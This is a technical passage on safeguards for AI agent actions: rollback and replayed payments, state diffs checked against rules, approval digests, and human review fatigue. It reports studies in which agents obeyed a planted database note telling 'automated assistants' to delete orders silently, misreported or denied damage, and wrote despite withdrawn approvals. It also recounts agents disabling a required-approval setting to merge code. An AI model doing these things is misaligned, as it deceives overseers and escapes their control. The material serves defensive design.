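Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a restore using Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Services usually recognise a retry by its reference number, and the bank would have rejected a second payment with the same number. An ordinary program can save the number and send it again, but a language model writes the whole request from scratch. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes.

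A note like AgentRewind's doesn't help here, because the agent crashes before it can write one. The record of the payment has to be stored where the restore won't change it. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply instead of sending the call. If the recipient or the amount is different, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

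Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be tricked. It might also prevent a second $500 payment that the user wanted. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents REMIT, a similar approach that works inside the software that saves and resumes the agent.

An outbox is simpler for the tea notice because the message has not been sent when the restore happens. But the monitor has to restore the outbox along with the files. Otherwise the second attempt will add a second notice, and φ's limit of one message will block the commit.

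Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. The reports don't show how often this happens, but none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent has the token again and no record of having used it. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

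*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should never give an agent more authority than it had just before. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback, so few researchers have had to face this problem. The server's list of used tokens needs the same protection, because it is stored data too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored Vault from a snapshot.

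## Computing the diff and checking it automatically

Once the monitor has both s and s′, it has to work out what changed and decide whether to commit. For the tea prices, one SQL query did both, because the rule covered a single table. A session that also touches files and an outbox needs a more general procedure:

1. The monitor stops the agent's processes, so that s′ stays fixed during the comparison.
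2. It computes the net diff, matching files by path and database rows by primary key. A key that exists only in s′ means an added row, a key that exists only in s means a deleted row, and a key in both with different contents means a modified row.
3. It removes noise, meaning changes that occur whatever the agent does, such as new timestamps and cache files.
4. It sorts each remaining change. A change is required if φ demands it and permitted if φ allows it without demanding it. It is forbidden if φ rules it out by name, as with a new coffee price, and unexplained if no line of φ mentions it.
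5. It commits if every required change is there and no change is forbidden or unexplained.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the same strict condition in a benchmark of 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. An agent fails if it makes any change that the task's author did not list, unless the change affects only fields on an ignore list. The condition must be strict because nobody can list every harmful change in advance.

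Forbidden and unexplained changes both make φ false. The monitor can abort at once on a forbidden change, such as a change to a coffee price. But an unexplained change often comes from a gap in φ, so it makes sense to keep the staged state until somebody has looked at it.

### The tea task with a planted error

Suppose the agent selects products with `category = 'tea' OR name LIKE '%tea%'`, perhaps to catch teas filed in the wrong category. The query also matches a coffee the shop sells called Steam-Dried Decaf, because "Steam" contains "tea". Suppose also that the table has an `updated_at` column and that the agent's script leaves a cache file behind.

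| Change from s to s′ | Number | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Tea price, up 5% | 40 | Required |
| Line at the end of CHANGELOG.md | 1 | Required |
| Notice in the outbox | 1 | Required |
| `updated_at` of a tea, set to a time within the session | 40 | Permitted |
| Price of Steam-Dried Decaf, from 8.00 to 8.40 | 1 | Forbidden |
| `updated_at` of Steam-Dried Decaf | 1 | Forbidden |
| New file .cache/prices.json | 1 | Unexplained |

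The monitor aborts, and the real decaf still costs 8.00. The 40-row limit alone would also have stopped this run, but without identifying the wrong row.

If the agent starts again from s and drops the second condition, only the cache file remains unexplained. Leaving the file out of the commit is safer than adding `.cache` to an ignore list, because then nobody has to determine whether the file was harmless.

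### What noise filters hide

A real change can go unnoticed in any ignored field or directory. Most filters can be narrowed and still remove nearly as much noise.

| Filter | A real change it can hide | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore `updated_at` | An old date on a coffee, which makes a nightly export skip it | Accept only times within the session, and only in rows with a required change |
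| Ignore caches and installed packages | Malicious code in a package | Leave these directories out of the commit and rebuild them |
| Ignore log files | Deleted entries about the session | Require the new log to begin with the whole of the old one |
| Ignore spaces and indentation | A line of Python that has moved out of its `if` block | Ignore them only in formats where they have no meaning |
| Ignore differences of one cent | A cent missing from every price | Round exactly as the database does |

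Checking only a sample of the data also filters out some changes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models tasks in an invented shop and compared the database before and after each one. They marked every 50th row in the live data as protected, and their main measure counted damage to those rows. In one task, the agent had to repair a failing revenue report. In about 3% of trials it deleted live orders without touching a protected row, so the main measure missed the deletions. A broader measure that included such deletions raised the number of trials with damage from 612 to 698, out of 7,344.

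A monitor can compute the full diff before applying its filters and save the entries they remove. If a mistake surfaces later, an investigator can see what the filters removed.

### Net diff or journal

A net diff compares the starting and ending states, whereas a journal such as YoloFS's lists changes in the order they happened. If an agent creates a scratch file and then deletes it, the journal has two records and the net diff has none.

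The monitor should check φ against the net diff rather than against each update in the journal. If an agent applies a required 5% price rise more than once, each update looks correct in the journal, but the net diff shows that the price rose by more than 5%.

Judging steps one at a time can also produce far more false alarms. Kaya and colleagues flagged any statement that deleted or updated data. The flag appeared in 90% of trials where the user had requested a limited deletion and 72% where the request was for a limited update. It also appeared in 70% of trials that called for raising Turkish customers' order totals by 10%, a task much like the tea example. Some of those trials may also have contained a harmful statement, but the flag couldn't distinguish it from the requested ones.

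A journal is still useful for finding out which command caused a change. It is essential if the agent works on live data, where a customer may pay a wrong price before the agent corrects it. But journals can have gaps. YoloFS's journal skips writes to a file that is already staged, so a line that the agent writes and then overwrites before the next snapshot leaves no trace.

### A rule, a second model or the agent

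A fixed rule is fast and always gives the same verdict on the same diff. Xiao and colleagues found that their fixed rules were competitive with model judges and other safeguards and took far less time per call. They checked sequences of tool calls, though, so their results don't show how often rules or model judges misread a diff. A rule also can't assess meaning, so it can confirm that the changelog gained one line but not that the line is true.

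A second model can read the line and compare it with the price changes, though less consistently than a rule, and it has to read text that an attacker may have written. Kaya and colleagues put a support note in the database with instructions for "automated assistants" to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On the four SQL databases they tested, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time. The agents used small models, and a larger model acting as a judge may resist better. Even so, it is safer to let the model raise objections but not overrule the fixed rule, because an instruction hidden in the diff could then suppress an objection but couldn't get a forbidden change approved.

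The agent knows why it took each step, which helps it interpret the diff. But if it misunderstood the task, it may misread the diff in the same way. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 68% of the agents whose reaction is known carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% made false claims about what had happened. Kaya and colleagues found damage in 739 trials. The agent wrote no final report in 123 of them, mostly because it ran out of turns, and at least 26 of the 616 reports from the other trials missed or denied the damaging change.

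### The YoloFS test

Agents may do better when they see a diff. To test this, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command also does hidden damage, and varied how hard the damage was to discover in advance.

| Level | Where the damage is hidden | Tasks | Damage undone by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One readable script | Clean-up, deployment, data migration | 2 of 3 |
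| L2 | A Makefile (a file of build instructions) that calls a script | Build, installation, formatting | 2 of 3 |
| L3 | A chain of at least three steps | Test run, packaging | 2 of 2 |
| L∞ | A compiled program without its source code | Code check, settings repair, optimisation | 2 of 3 |

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. After each command, Claude Code received a list of the files the command had created, modified or deleted, and it could return to an earlier snapshot. No one had told it to look for damage. In the formatting task, it saw that two source files had changed and two documentation files were gone. It returned to the earlier snapshot, read the script and concluded that the script was not a real formatter.

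With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without it, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and in the remaining one it took the program apart and asked the user before running it.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job:

- The deployment script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment.
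- The installation script overwrote two settings files with production defaults. The agent decided that the new contents looked safe.
- The settings repair reset two settings files. The agent read them and took the changes for the expected fixes.

Whether damage survived depended on how closely it resembled the task, not on how hard it was to see in the code. Rules written beforehand would have caught the damage from the deployment ("nothing outside the staging directory changes") and the installation ("existing settings files stay the same"). The settings repair needs a more detailed rule because the task involves editing those files. One possible rule is that every setting valid in s keeps its value in s′.

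The test shows that an agent can recognise damage from a diff without being prompted to look for it, but not how often it will. Even if the 11 tasks were a random sample, 8 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 90%. Two or three tasks per level are also too few to show whether the level matters. The diffs were short, whereas a build in a large project can change thousands of files, which makes one deleted source file much easier to overlook.

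All 11 commands were harmful, so an agent that undid everything would have had a perfect score. Zhong and colleagues partly address this with a separate set of 112 routine file tasks. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of them, so it rarely undid work that the user wanted. But each task asked for a single operation, which left little in the diff to misinterpret.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

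*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the most direct measurement. Its benchmark has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and 4 of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The benchmark checks every change the agent makes, so it also counts changes that the agent later reverses, which would not appear in a net diff.

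Among runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised change. Most of these cases (192 of 252) came from 45 tasks in which the request is deliberately ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. The benchmark automatically counts the goal of these tasks as met. On the other tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) contained an unauthorised change.

Kaya and colleagues found that 8.3% of their trials ended with protected rows lost or altered without justification. They also cite SABER, a benchmark that judges coding agents by the final state of their workspace. Every model tested on it took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases. The rates probably differ so much because the benchmarks set different numbers of traps. The models in Kaya and colleagues' trials were also small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Neither rate estimates how often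 agents make unrequested changes in ordinary work.

Other benchmarks report only whether the whole diff was right. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares the final state of 507 business tasks with the expected state and fails an agent for any wrong, missing or extra change. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of individual attempts, so at most 33.5% contained an unrequested change. It passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks, so one pass is no reason to skip the check on the next run. Pysklo and colleagues also combine the different kinds of failure, and the best of the nine models they tested passed 76% of tasks.

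### When most alarms are false

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 agent sessions, of which 2% are harmful. The check detects 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or 27%. In general, if h is the share of harmful sessions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

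share of alarms that are real = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. With the detection rate d at 100%, 20 of 69 alarms are real, or 29%. Lowering the false-alarm rate f from 5% to 1% instead raises the share to about 65%, because nearly all sessions are harmless and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

A benchmark with many traps can hide this problem. If 15.2% of sessions were harmful, as in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about 76% of the same check's alarms would be correct. In the shop, a much smaller share would be.

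Measurements of false alarms are scarce. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people judged 106 changes without knowing the benchmark's verdicts. A majority considered 6 of the 58 flagged changes authorised and none of the 48 permitted changes unauthorised. They reached no clear majority on 28 of the 106, so the true number of false alarms could be higher. Kaya and colleagues read the six trials that their program had flagged for delayed damage, such as a setting that deletes data later, and found only one real case. These figures give the share of alarms that were false, but calculating f requires a count of harmless sessions. The rate for Kaya and colleagues' flag on individual statements is closer to f, since the flag appeared in 70% of trials with a requested price rise. At that rate, the shop would get 686 false alarms and 18 real ones.

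Loosening the rule is the simplest way to get fewer alarms, but it also hides real violations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* rescored the same agent behaviour under looser rules. The rate of unauthorised changes fell from 15.2% to 13.3% when an agent could do anything to an object it had permission to change in some way. It fell to 7.6% when only changes visible outside the organisation counted.

A better approach is to remove the causes of noise. The shop can run a script known to be correct in place of the agent and examine the diff. Any unexpected change then comes from the tools, and the shop can fix it at its source, for example by moving a cache out of the directory or matching the database's rounding.

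When an exemption is unavoidable, it can be made conditional on a requested change. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* only lets an agent mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying or archiving it, so an agent that marks the whole inbox as read still fails.

A second model can also review sessions with unexplained changes, while forbidden changes still trigger an immediate abort. Suppose for simplicity that all 67 alarms come from unexplained changes. If the model correctly dismisses 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real one, 27 alarms remain, of which 17 are real. A person then has 27 alarms to read instead of 67, but one more error is missed.

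The shop can measure f by running the check on sessions that someone has confirmed as harmless. If about 300 such sessions produce no false alarms, the shop can be reasonably sure that f is below 1%. It should also measure d, since a change that removes false alarms may make the check miss real damage. Before their trials, Kaya and colleagues planted known damage in every database and confirmed that their diff detected it. The shop can repeat such a test after every change to φ or its filters.

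## Human approval as a vote in a two-phase commit

Some changes need a person's decision after the automatic check, either because no line of φ covers them or because the shop wants a manager to see every price rise. That decision has to be part of a commit that spans a database, a file directory and a chat service. The person can be one more voter in a two-phase commit, but people don't behave the way the protocol requires voters to.

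### The protocol and its crash cases

In the tea task the monitor is the coordinator, and the systems that hold the changes are the participants.

1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. A participant that can commit writes a prepare record to disk, with everything it needs to finish the change or undo it after a crash. It then votes yes. A participant that can't commit votes no and discards its changes.
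3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record to its own disk, and that write is the decision. If a vote is no or missing, the decision is to abort.
4. The coordinator announces the decision. The participants carry it out, release their locks and acknowledge.

By voting yes, a participant promises not to abort or commit on its own. Its locks let it keep that promise by preventing anyone else from changing the rows in the meantime.

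| Crash | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Database, before it votes | The monitor receives no vote and aborts after a timeout. The restarted database finds no prepare record and discards its changes. |
| Database, after it votes yes | The restarted database finds the prepare record, keeps the rows locked and asks the monitor for the decision. |
| Monitor, before it writes the commit record | The restarted monitor finds no commit record and aborts. Until then, every participant that voted yes has to wait with its locks. |
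| Monitor, after it writes the commit record | The restarted monitor sends the decision again to anyone who hasn't acknowledged it. |

In PostgreSQL, `PREPARE TRANSACTION` carries out step 2 and `COMMIT PREPARED` carries out step 4. An ordinary directory has no such commands, but staging can provide the durable record. YoloFS, for example, keeps its journal and staged files on disk and rebuilds the agent's view from them after a crash. Most chat services can't prepare a message either, so the notice stays in the outbox until the monitor has decided.

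### A voter who may never answer

Suppose the monitor treats the shop's manager as an ordinary participant and asks everyone to prepare at once. The database locks the 40 tea rows and votes yes within milliseconds, but the manager is in a meeting until three. Anyone who tries to edit one of those teas has to wait until then. If the manager is on holiday, the locks stay, because the database must hold them until the transaction is committed or rolled back. Restarting PostgreSQL doesn't clear them, since prepared transactions are designed to survive restarts.

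The person therefore has to vote first, while the changes wait on a branch or in staging and nothing holds a lock. The database and the other systems prepare only after the person approves, and their part takes seconds.

The monitor also needs a deadline, and it must treat a missed deadline as a vote to abort. Otherwise an agent could commit anything while the manager was away. Aborting loses only the staged work, and the monitor can often keep that work for later. In YoloFS, when a command is waiting for permission to read a sensitive file, the filesystem denies the read after a timeout so that the agent can carry on. When the session is over, however, the user can leave the changes staged and review them later.

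Without locks, though, the manager's yes no longer guarantees anything about the state at commit. The approval has to record what the manager approved:

approval = (H(Δ), v, version of φ, approver, expiry, used or unused)

Here Δ is the diff, H(Δ) is its digest (a hash of the whole diff), and v is the version of the data from which the monitor computed it. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The agent finishes. The monitor computes Δ from version v and evaluates φ. If φ forbids a change, the monitor aborts without asking anyone.
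2. The monitor stores Δ, shows it to the manager and sets a deadline.
3. The manager approves, and the monitor saves the approval record.
4. The monitor opens a short transaction and locks the rows it needs. It checks that the approval is unused and unexpired, that the staged diff still has the digest H(Δ), and that the data is still at version v.
5. If everything matches, the monitor applies Δ, marks the approval as used, and takes the participants through the two phases.

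The digest has to cover old and new values, file contents, the outbox and the name of the target database. Without the database name, an approval for the test shop would also work on the real one. The monitor also has to list the rows in a fixed order and write numbers in a fixed format, or the same diff could produce two digests. And it should generate the manager's screen from the stored Δ, because the digest can't verify that a separately written summary matches Δ.

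### A tea price changes during the review

| Time | Event | Live Darjeeling price | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The monitor shows the manager a diff with Darjeeling going from 4.00 to 4.20 | 4.00 | 7 |
| 10:40 | A colleague cuts the price of Darjeeling | 3.80 | 8 |
| 11:00 | The manager approves the diff | 3.80 | 8 |
| 11:01 | The monitor checks the approval | 3.80 | 8 |

The digest matches at 11:01 because nobody has touched the staged diff. But committing it would raise the price of the Darjeeling from 3.80 to 4.20 (10.5%) and wipe out the colleague's price cut. Only the version check catches this. Conversely, if the agent is still running and rewrites the changelog line after the manager has read it, the version stays at 7 but the digest changes, so an approval needs both checks.

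### Approvals that covered the wrong thing

Both mistakes have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws in agent products that the vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code.

In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code let a user approve a plugin at one fixed commit and then used the tip of a branch with the same name. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the approval, and it carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually just before execution. The advisories show how approvals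 fail but not how often, particularly because so many of them concern a single product.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorization. When the service writes a change, it must find one complete justification for that exact change. A justification is complete if the approval is still in force, the versions of the facts it relied on are still current, the earlier steps are finished, the approved change matches the requested one, and nobody has cancelled the route.

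The parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approves the tea diff at version 7 and never withdraws that approval. A colleague then changes a price, and the manager approves a new diff at version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later. If a monitor checks separately that some approval is in force and that some approval names the current version, the version 7 approval passes the first check and the version 8 approval passes the second. Both checks pass even though nobody currently approves a change at version 8.

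The proposed gate, CommitGate, chooses a complete justification, and the database checks it again in the same transaction as the write. The database can't lock approvals stored in another service, so that service issues a single-use reservation with a short expiry, which the database uses up as it writes. If the manager withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation remains valid until it expires.

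### Do agents notice a withdrawn approval?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether an agent would stop by itself. The instructions in 18 tasks allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts. The agent then got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the runs that ended in an unauthorized change.

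| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's API refused some of its runs. Without a signal, many of these failures were unavoidable because the agent's other tools couldn't reveal a withdrawn approval. Those tools could reveal 14 of the 36 changes, but Sonnet still made an unauthorized change in 9 of those 14 cases and GPT in 8. The notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, and GPT was the only model that nearly always did.

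An agent can't detect a withdrawal of authority that happens after it last reads the state. In the agent framework LangChain, an approved call runs without a new check and without giving the model another turn. When Santos-Grueiro changed the facts after the agent's last read but before the call ran, LangChain still applied all 28 writes that had lost their authority. In matching runs, an added check refused all 28, but this result was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The check would have missed any change that the rule didn't cover.

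One failure happened without outside interference. All five models put two approved writes to the same support ticket into a single message. The first write changed the ticket's version, so the approval for the second was out of date before the second write ran. Forty separately approved changes to tea prices could invalidate one another's approvals in the same way if they shared a version number, which is a good reason to approve the diff as a whole.

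### How often a strict check blocks safe commits

A version check on the whole price list also blocks the commit when a colleague has changed only the price of the espresso beans. Suppose the shop has 1,000 products and somebody edits one every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that no edit arrives during a review of t hours is e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of edits per hour. If the check covers the whole price list, the chance for a four-hour review is e^(−0.5 × 4), or 14%. If it covers only the 40 teas, and edits are spread evenly across products, λ is 0.02 and the chance is 92%.

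Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role. They compared different checks on a PostgreSQL database by changing the data just before each write, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the operation unsafe.

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Undeclared hazards let through |
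|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The row has the same version | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| The stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 5 of 5 |

None of the three let through an unsafe write when the stated conditions covered the danger. The condition check also let far more useful work finish, with 74% of all trials ending safely compared with 38% for the version check. But when Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three because they happened to alter the row, but missed the two that arose in other tables.

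The 80% depends on how many harmless changes of each kind the researchers chose to include, so it isn't a forecast for the tea shop. In a separate test with 16 programs writing at random times, the version check unnecessarily blocked 5% to 46% of attempts, depending on how many of the competing writes were harmless.

The shop can combine the two methods. If the version has changed, the monitor merges the agent's work into a fresh branch, tests φ again, as it would after any merge, and then compares the new diff with the approved digest. A new espresso price leaves the digest the same, so the approval can stand. If there is a conflict, or φ fails, the decision goes back to the manager. The remaining risk is a change in something that neither the diff nor φ covers. For example, if a supplier cut its tea prices during the review, the manager might no longer want the price rise, but these checks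 would not detect the change. Giving the approval a short expiry limits that risk.

The version number has to come from the monitor's own records. When Zheng and colleagues used the version that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. The information that the monitor gives after a refusal also affects whether agents try the unsafe write again. They did so 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 2% when they were told which condition had failed and were shown the current value.

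### Whose vote it was

An approval is supposed to show that a person agreed, but the record may show only which account was used. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own GitHub account. In the final two weeks, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by an automatic dependency updater, had passed their tests and been approved by an account other than the change author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account.

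Manji had decided some of those 71 himself and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which. Before the rules took full effect, agents had also used the account to switch off the approval requirement. One script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. If an agent can use the approver's credentials, the approver's vote adds no protection against that agent.

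In Bashi AI's records, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals over 19 days because the code had changed after the review. In 29 of those cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort. That makes it a poor use of a reviewer, who could easily get into the habit of approving changed diffs with as little effort.

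The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A monitor that counts votes should treat a conditional approval as a no.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub projects in which people reviewed code from AI agents. The study selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such contributions, giving 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rates are low because a review could also ask for corrections or only comment.

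When reviews are ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fall from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is safer because it compares people with themselves, whereas busy reviewers may account for more of the last tenth of the pooled reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

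People may have approved more because the agents' code got better, rather than because of habituation. The agents' developers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue for habituation because people commented less as they approved more, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Contribution size stayed about the same, but that doesn't rule out better code either, since a change can improve without getting shorter.

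A general loosening of standards is an unlikely explanation for the rise in approval of agents' code, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. That leaves growing trust in agents, which may or may not have been justified, though workload may also have contributed. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because contributions spent longer in a queue. That is far too long to hold a database lock.

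### Permission prompts

People approve requests during an agent's session much more readily. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93% from the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

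If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. A better test is to include commands known to be dangerous and count how many the reviewers stop. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic did this, and its testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 14%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results when it made that kind of classifier the default, so an independent test would be valuable.

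Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They probably reject some of these because they want a different approach, not because they found a mistake. But people do refuse when they can see a whole proposal while refusing is still useful, and a diff at the end of a session gives them that opportunity.

Fatigue and poor prompts also appear in the 290 accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the accidents. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

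### The case for removing the reviewer

Monperrus (2026) concludes in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of code, because agents can find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes more cheaply than colleagues can. Monperrus also argues that people can't keep up with the amount of code agents write, so their approval becomes a formality that looks like a safeguard. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

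The claim about formality fits the permission-prompt test, at least for rapid decisions on single commands. The claim that agents are good enough is weaker. *The End of Code Review* presents no new data, and its main evidence is that agents can fix known bugs, which is different from judging whether a change is wanted. An agent may also miss errors that a similar model made when writing the code. Monperrus acknowledges this and suggests using several different models.

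Both engineers whom Manji surveyed said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic run had passed. They found little value in reading the diff alone, which is also the part of a review that agents do most easily. Two people at one company are thin evidence, but the distinction is useful when deciding what to ask of a reviewer.

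For the tea task, an automated check of φ can cover all 40 prices faster and more reliably than any manager, but the manager can judge whether a 5% rise is still sensible now that a competitor has cut its prices.

### What YoloFS's interaction count leaves out

Asking the user once at the end should interrupt them less often than asking about each command. The table shows the average number of times a user had to respond per task in Zhong and colleagues' 112 single-operation file tasks. The YoloFS column is Claude Code running on YoloFS.

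| Location of the files | YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reached through a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 figure for YoloFS excludes the final review. The researchers counted only the times when the agent couldn't continue without the user, which for YoloFS meant permission requests. The figure of zero for tasks inside the project confirms this, because those tasks include overwriting and deleting files, and YoloFS stages such changes until the user commits them.

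Adding one review per task would bring YoloFS to at most 1.4 responses, more than Claude Code's 0.9. The true figure would be lower, since reading a file leaves nothing to commit. But one-operation tasks are the worst case for a final review, because a real session spreads the review over many operations. If the averages held for a session of n operations, YoloFS would need 0.4n + 1 responses and Claude Code 0.9n, so YoloFS would need fewer in any session of more than two operations. The averages probably wouldn't hold exactly, because the test used "don't ask again" whenever it could, which would save more prompts in a longer session.

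Codex matches YoloFS's 0.4 by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when a command has to run outside it. But its changes inside the project take effect immediately, so the equal scores don't mean that users have equal control. Counting responses also doesn't measure reading time, and reviewing the result of 200 operations takes longer than answering one prompt.

### What to show a reviewer, and when to ask

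For the tea task, an approval screen could contain the following, with anything unexpected near the top.

| Part of the screen | Content in the tea task |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Raise tea prices by 5%", in the requester's own words |
| Changes that φ doesn't explain | One new file, .cache/prices.json |
| Expected changes, grouped | 40 tea prices up 5%, with old and new values and the largest rises first |
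| Text that other people will read | The full changelog line and team notice |
| Something outside the diff | The shop's website running on the branch, and the current supplier prices |
| Terms of the approval | Computed at 10:00 from version 7; expires at 17:00; nobody can unsend the notice |

The approval screen can also show the agent's explanation, but below the computed diff and labelled as the agent's own. It needs only two options, "approve" and "reject", and a space for reasons. A manager who wants a different notice rejects the diff, and the corrected version gets a new digest.

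The shop can time its approval requests as YoloFS does, with one before each sensitive read and a single one at the end for all the staged changes. If φ covers a routine change completely and the shop can easily reverse it, a request adds little and may be approved without being read. The shop could therefore let small price corrections through without approval and still require it for anything that sends a message or moves money.

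The shop can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a staged diff with a known error, such as a coffee among the teas, and blocking its commit even if they approve it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the shop should move the check for that kind of error into φ or show reviewers fewer, shorter diffs.

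## Actions whose effects leave the snapshot

A rollback can't unsend the tea notice or undo anything else an agent does to a system that the monitor has no snapshot of. In several incidents in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing reached real systems outside the test environment, and restoring a sandbox doesn't repair those systems. The monitor therefore has to decide how to treat an outside action before it happens.

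### Delay, compensate or neither

The right way to handle an action whose effects leave the snapshot depends on whether the agent can continue without the real reply and whether a later action can offset the effect.

| Kind of action | Example | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| It can wait | The team notice about tea prices | Hold it in the outbox, release it at commit and discard it on abort |
| It can't wait, but another action can offset it | A courier booking whose number the agent needs for a label | Make the call now, with the cancellation prepared in advance |
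| It can't wait and nothing offsets it | A bid in a live tea auction | Have a person approve the exact bid first, or place it themselves |

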